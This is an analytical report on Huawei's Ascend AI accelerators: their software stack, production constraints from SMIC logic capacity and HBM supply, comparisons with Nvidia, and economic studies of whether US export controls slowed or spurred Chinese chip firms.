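The American design-software companies Synopsys and Cadence stopped supporting Huawei in 2019. In March 2023 Huawei announced that it and its Chinese partners had developed design tools for chips at 14 nm and above. It didn't have to prove this, and it didn't say that the tools were as good as the American ones. Every Ascend chip is made on a process below 14 nm, so Huawei must have designed the 950 with more advanced tools. It may have used old copies of the American programs, unlicensed newer ones, or tools of its own that it hasn't announced. Outsiders don't know how much it relied on each.

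Since 2019, Huawei has designed several generations of phone processors and accelerators without lawful support from its main software suppliers. The lack of support evidently didn't stop it from designing 7 nm and 5 nm class chips, though it may have slowed the work and made the chips less efficient.

Chinese companies will probably find the fit between software and factory the hardest part to copy. EDA programs can accurately predict how fast a signal will travel only after engineers have adjusted them to measurements from a particular foundry's wafers. TSMC does this with its software suppliers years before a new process goes into production. SMIC and Huawei have to do it themselves, or with Empyrean and its smaller rivals. Engineers learn to do this through practice, which Chinese software companies are now getting because their American competitors can't legally work on SMIC's newest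 processes.

### CANN and CUDA

Nvidia's CUDA dates from 2007, and Huawei introduced CANN more than ten years later. According to Blablová and Rahman, developers often describe CANN as unstable and poorly documented, with frequent crashes, and Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them move their code.

Part of the difficulty was in the chips. On earlier Ascends, each instruction applied to a whole block of numbers at once, which uses silicon efficiently but makes irregular tasks awkward to program. CUDA programmers write instructions for a single thread, and Nvidia's chips run thousands of threads that can each take a different path. Huawei added hardware for this approach to the 950, even though it was shrinking the dies. Its designers evidently thought easier programming was worth losing some computing power.

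Good software makes a very large difference to what a chip can do. SemiAnalysis ran two model-serving programs on the same Nvidia rack, at the same speed for each user. One produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip and the other 9,228. This nearly fivefold difference is about as large as the gap between an H100 and a much later Nvidia chip.

Independent measurements of Ascend chips are scarce. DeepSeek's engineers found in early 2025 that the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance when running models. Blablová and Rahman interpret this as 60% of the H100's theoretical maximum, which would mean that the 910C reached about 80% of its own theoretical maximum. But H100s reach only 70 to 75% of theirs in tests. If DeepSeek compared the two chips' actual speeds, the 910C reached less than 60% of its theoretical maximum.

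Huawei's own results are better. Its engineers reported in 2025, with the start-up SiliconFlow, that each 910C in a CloudMatrix 384 generated 1,943 tokens a second with DeepSeek's R1 model. They said this was more, relative to the chip's theoretical speed, than published results for Nvidia's chips. Huawei was reporting on its own product, with software tuned for that one model and machine, so the results show what experts can get from the hardware more than what an ordinary customer would.

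Training is harder than serving because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks. One faulty chip or program can halt them all, whereas a fault in serving affects only some users. Although DeepSeek's training run on Ascend chips failed, others have reported success with Chinese chips. The Chinese company iFlytek said in January 2024 that it had trained a language model entirely on domestic chips, and Huawei's engineers have described training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascends, at 30% of the chips' theoretical speed. But the publicly known runs used several thousand chips, while leading American companies train on hundreds of thousands.

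DeepSeek has since gone back to using Ascend chips to serve its models. It adapted a newer model to them and plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese companies still train largely on Nvidia's chips.

No export rule stops Huawei from writing better software, but its CANN software needs more users. Epoch AI thinks that Chinese AI companies could do for Huawei what American ones did for Nvidia, because they are short of computing power and more willing to publish how their models work. IEEE ComSoc reports that Huawei plans to spend 15 billion yuan ($2.1 billion) a year for five years on open-source computing and on attracting developers. Huawei has also promised to publish most of CANN's code and to give outside developers computing power and 30,000 development boards a year.

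Publishing the code lets customers fix faults themselves, but someone still has to find them. Huawei counted 5,270 monthly active developers in September 2026. Nvidia reports millions of registered developers, though registration is a looser measure than monthly activity. Chinese programmers also have to choose between Huawei's software and that of several domestic rivals. Gao Linli, an executive at one of them, Moore Threads, wants the same code to run on all Chinese chips because adapting to each vendor's tools is too burdensome for developers, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026).

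## How many chips China can make

Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend chips it makes, and SMIC doesn't say how much of its capacity goes to them, so analysts have to estimate both. Their figures differ widely even for the same year. According to McGuire's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the US Commerce Department in June 2025 put China's output of AI chips that year at 200,000. Three months later, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), estimated 805,000 for Huawei alone.

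Some of the confusion is about units. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Huawei plans to produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. Each 910C contains two dies, so counting each die as a chip could overstate output twofold.

### Wafers, yield and memory

An accelerator needs both logic dies and memory, and whichever runs out first limits output:

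finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

The number of good Ascend logic dies equals the wafers the foundry starts, times the share it gives to Ascend, times the dies per wafer, times the yield. Only the dies per wafer are easy to calculate. Analysts infer the rest from equipment purchases, suppliers' shipments and information from people in the industry.

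For 2026, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s. At roughly 25 chips per wafer, the result of the yield assumed earlier, SMIC would need

1,070,000 / 25 ≈ 43,000 wafers a year

or 3,600 a month. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and better at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, so the Ascend 950 would take about 6% of it. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* suggests a smaller base. SMIC's goal there is a fivefold increase over two years to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. Huawei's share would still be only 18%.

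These calculations probably understate how hard it is to make the logic chips. The capacity figures combine the N+3 process, which the 950 needs, with SMIC's older 7 nm processes, and phone processors and other Chinese accelerators compete for the same lines. JP Morgan's analysts also estimate that a wafer takes about eight months to become a finished Ascend at SMIC, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC. At that rate, wafers started after April 2026 would not reach customers until 2027.

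Even so, most analysts think memory will run out first, and Beijing's behaviour supports them. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials in the 2025 trade talks asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but didn't ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Because memory limits how many chips Huawei can make, Epoch AI counts the chips by where their memory comes from. It converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second. The 910C doesn't support the 8-bit format, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds for that chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same 8-bit comparison.

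| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | | 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000, and the small difference is probably rounding. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's share is then

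880,000 / 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each does nearly seven times as much arithmetic. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Huawei's total computing power reaches 6% of Nvidia's. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), which summarizes this work, appeared just after Huawei brought its next chips forward and still puts the gap at roughly 25 times. The comparison uses theoretical speeds, so it probably understates the gap.

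Some rows in the table are less certain than others. The 750,000 950PRs are a reported production target, and nobody outside Huawei has counted them. Epoch AI points out that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, but this is weak confirmation because that figure is also a company plan.

The 910C figure comes from subtraction. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of China's stockpile of 13 million foreign HBM stacks went to Huawei, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025 Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. If a fifth of packages failed, that used up

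(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) / 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks

The 2.8 million left over are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because it thinks smuggled memory was used in place of some of the stockpile in 2025. It infers the smuggling from unexplained revenue jumps at two distributors of Samsung products and calls the result highly speculative.

A subtraction like this magnifies errors. If Huawei got 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, the remainder would fall from 280,000 chips to 150,000. The overall comparison is much less sensitive to such errors, since removing every chip that depends on smuggled memory lowers Huawei's share only to about 3%.

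### What happens when the foreign memory runs out

Epoch AI also estimates the output Huawei could sustain with Chinese HBM alone, without its stockpile or smuggling. For 2026, the estimate is 240,000 950DTs (second row of the table), or about 120,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times larger. The next table splits this gap into how much usable memory each company has and how much computing power it pairs with each gigabyte.

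| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The memory gap shrinks because CXMT is converting production lines to HBM. Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT from SemiAnalysis: 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI allocates 75% of the output to Huawei in 2026 and 65% by 2028, since Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers also need memory. A smaller Chinese manufacturer, XMC, adds about a tenth as much.

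Timing affects the estimate more than any of these shares. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the wafer production rates only in December, and allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip. Together, these assumptions cut its 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Without them, Chinese memory would appear able to support almost a million 950DTs a year already.

The gap in computing power per gigabyte widens mainly because Nvidia will be selling much faster chips by 2028. Epoch AI had to guess the specifications of one of them, the Rubin Ultra. Huawei's own plans also widen the gap, because the Ascend 960 is due to have twice the computing power of the 950 but three times the memory of the 96 GB version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026. Huawei could give each chip less memory and make more chips, but it would then need more logic dies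 from SMIC.

Using only Chinese memory, Huawei would produce about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory bandwidth, its output would be 3% of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI also tested more generous assumptions. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese companies supplied, it would pay more than $40 billion and make only 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. If Chinese factories started two million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and used 30% of them for HBM, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is between an eighth and a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

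### CXMT's progress

CXMT had 10% of worldwide revenue from DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, in the second quarter of 2026, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). It started stacking DRAM chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM) more recently. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that the company was making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of HBM in Nvidia's B300.

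In late October, Reuters' sources said that CXMT would begin limited production of HBM3E within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its output met specifications. The share was about 70% for SK Hynix, according to Popa's summary of the Reuters report. In tests, CXMT's version performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. Mass production could follow in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

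Yields this low could improve quickly. If the figures describe finished eight-layer stacks and every failure happens in stacking, a 25% yield means that each layer goes on correctly 84% of the time, and a 70% yield means 96%. Raising the success rate per layer from 84% to 96% would nearly triple CXMT's output per wafer. CXMT also has most of the machines it needs. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the company could still buy Japanese tools for the vertical connections through each die, and could run older bonding machines more slowly at little extra cost.

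For 2026, though, Epoch AI may have expected too much. The 240,000 950DTs it expected would need at least 960,000 stacks of Chinese HBM. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. Either the 950DT's memory comes from a supplier that outsiders haven't identified, or Huawei will make fewer 950DTs than Epoch AI expected. If Huawei made no chips with Chinese memory, its total for the year would be about 750,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's.

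### Why other estimates differ

In his December 2025 essay, McGuire argued against letting Nvidia sell H200s to China. To avoid understating Huawei's output, he doubled the highest public estimates available to him, assuming 800,000 Ascends in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's output would then be 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Without the doubling, it would be under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

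His 4% is close to Epoch AI's 3.8% only because he assumed higher output for both Huawei and Nvidia. He split the two million chips of 2026 equally between the 910C and the 950, which makes about 1.27 million H100-equivalents, some 45% more than Epoch AI's total. He also expected Nvidia to make 6.75 million chips instead of 5.9 million. His estimate has no separate limit for memory, so it allows Huawei's output to double every year. Huawei's share still falls because Nvidia's output grows faster.

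Patel and colleagues were far more pessimistic than Epoch AI about 2026. They expected CXMT to make about two million HBM stacks, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. CXMT doesn't explain the difference, because Epoch AI assumes even less Chinese memory. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei would run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, and they considered slower, ordinary memory unsuitable for leading language models. But Huawei's 950PR uses a cheaper, slower memory, and in Epoch AI's count it makes up half of all Ascends in 2026.

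SemiAnalysis was much more optimistic about logic. It thought that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026, and that SMIC's whole advanced capacity could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year. Even 20 million dies from 60,000 wafers a month would require about 28 good dies per wafer. Epoch AI's assumed defect rate gives about 14 for dies the size of the 910C's. SemiAnalysis must therefore expect yields at least twice as high, and it called its yield assumptions conservative. This disagreement matters less now that Huawei has switched to smaller dies.

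Early in 2026 the policy researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire computing power equivalent to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300s that year, with a 90% range from 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% of it to come from legally imported H200s and 25% from domestically made Ascends. The rest would come from smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign factories had made for Chinese front companies.

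A B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, so his total is around 800,000 H100-equivalents, less than Epoch AI expects from Huawei alone. His domestic Ascends come to about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 260,000 910Cs. That is close to SemiAnalysis's figure, and like SemiAnalysis, he attributed it to a shortage of HBM.

His forecast implied about 480,000 H200s, which now looks much too high. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October would amount to roughly 100,000 at $25,000 each, and hardly any had arrived before August. If Beijing released the 600,000 that are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, he would have been right about the amount and wrong only about the year. His total also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. He cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that one cluster in South-East Asia, which ByteDance rents from Oracle, might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents. That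 would equal more than three quarters of everything he expected China to acquire.

### Sales and prices in 2026

Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, based on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. That is hard to reconcile with 1.5 million chips, because it works out at $8,000 each. At the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed for the 950DT, 320,000 of them would bring in $6.4 billion. The other 1.18 million chips would have to average about $4,700, which seems very low given that more than a third of them are 910Cs with eight stacks of HBM.

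The revenue figure could be low for 1.5 million chips for several reasons. Huawei puts some of its chips in its own data centres, where they may not count as sales. The orders came before the price rises, and the 950PR may be cheap. But Huawei may instead be making fewer than 1.5 million chips, and the revenue figure is one of the better reasons to think so.

Eric Xu of Huawei claimed at the end of September that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. He admitted that reliable figures for Nvidia's share were hard to get, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian report. The claim is plausible, but it is poor evidence of how much Huawei can make, because the American and Chinese governments had blocked almost everything Nvidia wanted to sell in China. Nvidia had about 66% of the Chinese market in 2024, by an estimate from the brokerage Bernstein, and Jensen Huang said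 in spring 2026 that its share had fallen to zero. The H200s it had begun to ship to China brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter before Xu spoke.

Xu acknowledged that Huawei lacked the capacity to satisfy customers even in China and said it would serve them before expanding abroad. Shilov reported in September that Huawei had shelved its overseas rollout for this reason.

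Prices also point to a shortage. When Huawei raised the 950DT's price by 60%, it told customers that components were scarce. Popa reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller Chinese rivals raised prices by 20% to 50% in September as memory became more expensive, and that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. Logic dies can't be the whole problem if buyers are paying that much for memory. Huawei's recent request that 960DT customers bring their own HBM is even more direct evidence of a memory shortage. But price rises don't show how many chips a company makes, since it would sell out whether it made 700,000 or 1.5 million.

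### DeepSeek's site and Horinger

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, half of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Filling that order in one year would leave all other customers with only enough chips for about 20 full-size SuperPoDs. The data centre is still under construction, so Huawei can probably spread the deliveries into 2027. The plan shows that DeepSeek expects Huawei to deliver that many of its scarcest chips, but Huawei could deliver fewer.

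Chips that Huawei has already installed are better evidence. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined a Huawei campus in the same region for Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units in satellite photographs, because a building can't run more chips than it can cool, and estimated that four buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. To tell which buildings were running, they looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for the coloured smears that turning fan blades leave in satellite images.

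Cottier and Bye estimated that three of the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. The calculation uses a reported occupancy rate of 76% for racks in the area, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The result is only partly independent of the production estimates, because Cottier and Bye used Epoch AI's sales data to decide which models were in the buildings.

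The size of Huawei's Horinger campus helps rule out the lowest estimates of China's AI chip output. Huawei's Wuhu campus is probably at least as large, so if China had made only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, the two sites could have absorbed about a year's output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by March 2026, which would put Horinger's share at a more believable 11% or so.

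Cottier and Bye calculated that Horinger had about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The American site had grown to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents by late November, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, so Horinger's 81,000 now amount to about 5.5%. Huawei is adding buildings too, and Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when a building designed for 100,000 Ascend 950s should open.

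## Did the controls slow Chinese firms or spur them?

Huawei's output is small next to Nvidia's, but Jensen Huang thinks it would be even smaller if Washington had let Chinese companies keep buying American chips. In May 2025 he told reporters in Taipei that the controls had been "a failure", according to Arab News' *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a ‘failure’* (2025). Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in a little over four years. Huang said the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster.

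Huang has kept to this view in 2026. In *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press report, he says that Nvidia was "competing just fine" before the controls and that its Chinese rivals have become "giants". In early December he warned that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026)). Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, similarly argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that Washington is creating the rival it fears by pushing Chinese firms towards local suppliers.

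The fall in Nvidia's market share is weak evidence that the controls spurred Chinese firms, because a ban on its best chips would have lowered the share even if Huawei's chips had not improved. The stronger argument is that the controls protected the domestic market. In 2019 Huawei sent its Ascend orders to TSMC, and Chinese AI companies bought from Nvidia, so SMIC and Huawei's software team had few demanding customers to learn from. The controls sent them those customers, much as a ban on imports would have done.

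### China's chip plans before the controls

Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing had already decided to build its own chip industry. In 2014 the Chinese government set up a national investment fund for chips, known as the Big Fund. The following year it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that aimed for Chinese-made chips to supply 70% of the home market by 2025. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) puts the fund's first phase at about $20 billion and its second, which began in 2019, at $28 billion. The third, in May 2024, was worth $47 billion, according to Mueller.

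The first phase of government spending on chips can't have been a response to the controls, because Washington didn't put Huawei on the Entity List until May 2019. The controls may have prompted the later increases, though the government had already spent $20 billion on chips and might have spent more anyway.

Before the controls, state money had not persuaded Chinese companies to buy from Chinese suppliers. Huawei could have ordered its chips from SMIC but chose TSMC because TSMC was better. The controls probably changed private companies' behaviour more than they changed Beijing's intentions. The clearest evidence is in chipmaking tools. The Internet Governance Project reports that Chinese toolmakers supplied less than 15% of their home market before the controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. In etching and thin-film deposition they now supply about 40%. Some of the growth may reflect government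 pressure. Since December 2025, Beijing has required factories seeking approval for new capacity to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers.

### Comparing firms that the rules hit with firms that they missed

Nobody can observe what Huawei would have done without the controls. Economists try to get around this by comparing firms that a rule affected with similar firms that it didn't:

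effect = (change among affected firms) − (change among similar unaffected firms)

The method works only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

The best evidence that controls spur innovation comes from an older rule. In 2006 BIS proposed to restrict exports of 77 types of product to Chinese military users. After a review it dropped 18 and controlled the rest from June 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Imports of the controlled products from all countries fell by 55%, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. The affected firms increased research spending by 49% and patent applications by 41%. These firms' Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled their patent applications in the restricted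 fields, though from a low base.

The main reason to doubt this conclusion is that BIS didn't choose the 18 products at random. It considered how useful each product was to the military and whether China could buy it elsewhere. The products it kept were therefore more likely to be ones Beijing already wanted to make at home. The rule also mostly covered ordinary machinery and electrical parts, which Chinese firms had a better chance of copying than an EUV machine.

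Studies of the Entity List give less support to Huang's argument. *Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, matched firms listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patent records. Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after adjusting for quality, measured by how often later patents cited them. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, while the others filed slightly more patents than before.

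This suggests that listing hurts firms mainly by cutting off contact with people, which fits theories of tacit knowledge. But in 2018 the US Justice Department also began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that discouraged joint research. Cao and colleagues allowed for policies that affected a whole sector, but this doesn't account for pressure aimed specifically at firms with American partners.

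Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, looked at company accounts instead. They work at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government. Compared with similar unlisted firms, listed firms lost 58% of their revenue, 33% of their employees and 36% of their assets, but their solvency did not change significantly.

Only 149 of the 1,227 listed Chinese firms had enough data, and each had to have reported for at least three years after its listing, which leaves out any that collapsed sooner. A bigger problem is that Albertson and colleagues couldn't see whether a listed firm had moved its business to a new, unlisted company, and they would have counted any such move as a loss. The average firm in their sample had about 640 employees and 700 million yuan ($100 million) in revenue before listing, so it is a poor guide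 to Huawei, which has more than a thousand times as much revenue.

### Research spending after listing

Economists disagree on whether Chinese firms spend more on research after the US puts them on its Entity List. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase between 2015 and 2022. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports a significant rise in research spending and patents, using data on companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports a 16.58% increase in research intensity in the year after listing, and attributes part of it to government subsidies.

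Research intensity usually means research spending divided by sales, so it also rises when sales fall. If a firm kept its research budget the same and lost 14% of its sales, its intensity would rise by

1 / (1 − 0.14) − 1 ≈ 16%

Albertson and colleagues found that revenue fell by 35% in the first year, though among different firms. Falling revenue can make research intensity, the share of revenue spent on research, misleading. Huawei's accounts show that its revenue fell from 891 to 637 billion yuan in 2021, after it lost TSMC as a supplier and sold part of its phone business. Its research spending hardly changed, at about 142 billion yuan, but its research intensity rose from 16% to 22%.

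*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026) measures how separate the two countries' technologies were in each field by counting how often Chinese and American patents cited each other. In the more separate fields, Chinese firms filed more patents but were less productive and less profitable, probably because they were spending money to reinvent what they could previously have bought or learned from abroad. But other factors, such as subsidies to Chinese producers, can also separate the two countries' technologies and affect profits directly.

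Han and colleagues agree with the World Bank economists that the gains went to firms connected to the sanctioned ones, not to the sanctioned firms themselves. Sanctioned firms and their customers did worse, while firms in the fields that supply them became more productive. For chips, that would mean SMIC did worse and the Chinese companies that sell it machines and chemicals did better.

### The cost to American suppliers

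Huang also says that lost sales will weaken American companies. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, by comparing American suppliers of newly restricted Chinese firms with similar-sized American exporters to China in the same industry. The table shows their results alongside those for listed Chinese firms. The two studies used different samples, so only large differences between their results are meaningful.

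| | Listed Chinese firms (Albertson and colleagues) | American suppliers (Crosignani and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −58% | −8.6% |
| Employees | −33% | −6.6% |
| Operating profit | No significant change (before tax) | Down by 25% of its average level |

The suppliers' shares also fell by 2.5% in the 20 days after an announcement, a total loss of about $130 billion across 156 companies. The main reason to doubt these results is that the suppliers relied more on Chinese customers than the comparison firms did, so other bad news about trade with China would have hurt them more.

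The Internet Governance Project concludes from estimates like these that the controls cost American companies more than Chinese ones. It estimates that the Chinese targets lost only $18 billion in market value. But that figure leaves out Huawei, the controls' most important target, because it has no publicly traded shares.

*Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?*, a rebuttal from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), accepts that controls reduce American companies' sales but argues that the companies' position relative to foreign competitors matters more. The effect on their research is unclear. According to Bonnet and colleagues, *Export controls and innovation performance* (Anwar, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that American suppliers innovated less. However, CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* reports a study that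 found no effect from the recent chip controls.

Crosignani and colleagues also found that listed Chinese firms lost American suppliers but gained Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. This supports the idea that controls bring new customers to Chinese industry, but the number of suppliers doesn't show whether the replacement parts were as good.

### The October 2022 rules

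Most of the firm-level studies use data that end too early to show the effects of the October 2022 rules. Bonnet and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied those rules using monthly trade data up to August 2024. They compared exports to China of the products the US had restricted with exports of other products and exports to other countries. American chip exports to China fell by 21%. Exports of chipmaking equipment to China from the other main producers rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year, and those from the European Union more than doubled.

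China was also building many new factories at the time, and would have bought more equipment even without the controls. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in each country's demand for broad groups of products, their estimate of the increase fell to about 37%. Buyers also rushed to make many of the purchases before the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect.

These imports don't fully support either side of the debate. They let Chinese foundries expand faster than Washington wanted, but SMIC was buying machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron instead of from Chinese toolmakers.

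### Napoleon's blockade and Germany's patents

Two historical studies separate effects that the chip controls combine. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018), the economist Réka Juhász studied France during the Napoleonic Wars, when a blockade disrupted trade with Britain. Smugglers brought in British goods that had previously crossed the Channel by longer routes, many through the Mediterranean, so northern France became much better sheltered from British competition while the south changed little. Juhász found that mechanised cotton spinning grew more in the regions where trade with Britain had become harder, and that they still had more of it decades later.

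This is good evidence that temporary protection can build an industry. But Juhász compared regions within France, so some of the growth in the north may have come at the expense of the south. The blockade kept out British yarn, but French spinners already had the machines they needed, because the spinning mule had reached the continent by 1799. American limits on Nvidia's chips similarly protect Huawei from a competitor, but the limits on EUV machines are closer to taking away the spinners' machines. French mills also suffered when imported raw cotton became scarce and expensive, as Huawei does with high-bandwidth memory.

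The other study is about access to knowledge. During the First World War, the American government confiscated German-owned patents and later licensed many of them to American firms. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) compared narrow fields of chemistry in which American firms received these licences with fields in which they didn't. American inventors' patenting rose by about 20% in the licensed fields, though the gain took years to appear. American firms may have asked for licences in the fields that looked most promising, which would exaggerate the effect.

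The patents alone were often not enough. Du Pont struggled to make German dyes and hired German chemists to help. American chemists benefited from access to German knowledge, while French spinners benefited from protection against British products. The chip controls protect Huawei from foreign competition but deny it much of the foreign knowledge, so neither study predicts their overall effect.

### Why patents and research budgets are poor measures

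A company applies for a patent in a market where it wants legal protection for an idea. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that American applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields, compared with other fields. American companies were still as inventive, but they probably had less to sell in China and so less reason to seek patents there.

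The choice of patent office also matters. Only about 1% of Chinese patents are also filed in the United States, according to *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026), so a study that relies on American filings misses nearly all of them. Counting Chinese filings can overstate innovation, because local governments paid companies for many years to apply for patents. Reported research spending may be inflated too, since China has given tax breaks to firms that report high budgets.

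Chipmakers also keep their most valuable manufacturing knowledge secret. A foundry that finds a better etching recipe has little reason to publish it in a patent, because it could rarely prove that a rival was using it. SMIC's patent filings may therefore show little about its yield. Density, yield and output are much closer to what the controls are meant to limit, but none of the firm-level studies uses them.

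### Different products and different dates

The effect of a control can also change over time. Yu, Wang and Zhang's *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* covers companies on China's stock exchanges from 2010 to 2017. Export controls at first reduced innovation at the targeted firms, because they had to use worse imported parts and had less money for research. In the long run, the controls pushed these firms to do more of their own research. In the study of the 2007 rule, the gains kept growing until the data ended in 2013. The October 2022 rules are only four years old, so firms' response to them may still be growing.

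The effect differs even more between products. The controls have helped Chinese etching-machine makers, which already had working products but needed customers. They have slowed AI chip manufacturing, which lacks a machine that has no Chinese substitute.

The ban on selling EUV lithography machines to China has both slowed Chinese firms and spurred them. SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, never let ASML deliver it. The ban also led to the secret EUV project in Shenzhen, which would have had much less support if SMIC could buy from ASML. If that project produces working chips around 2030, as people close to it expect, the ban will have kept SMIC without EUV for more than a decade, but it will also have led China to build a toolmaker it might otherwise never have had.

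## How long catching up takes

People close to the Shenzhen project hope for working chips from a Chinese EUV machine around 2030. Even if they are right, China could still be well behind, because TSMC will have moved on by then. Analysts measure the distance either as a lag in years or as a gap, which is the leader's performance today divided by the follower's. If the leader's performance grows by a factor g every year and the follower is L years behind, then

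gap = g^L

The table gives the gap for a few cases.

| Lag | Leader improves 40% a year | Leader improves 60% a year | Leader doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 3 years | 2.7 | 4.1 | 8 |
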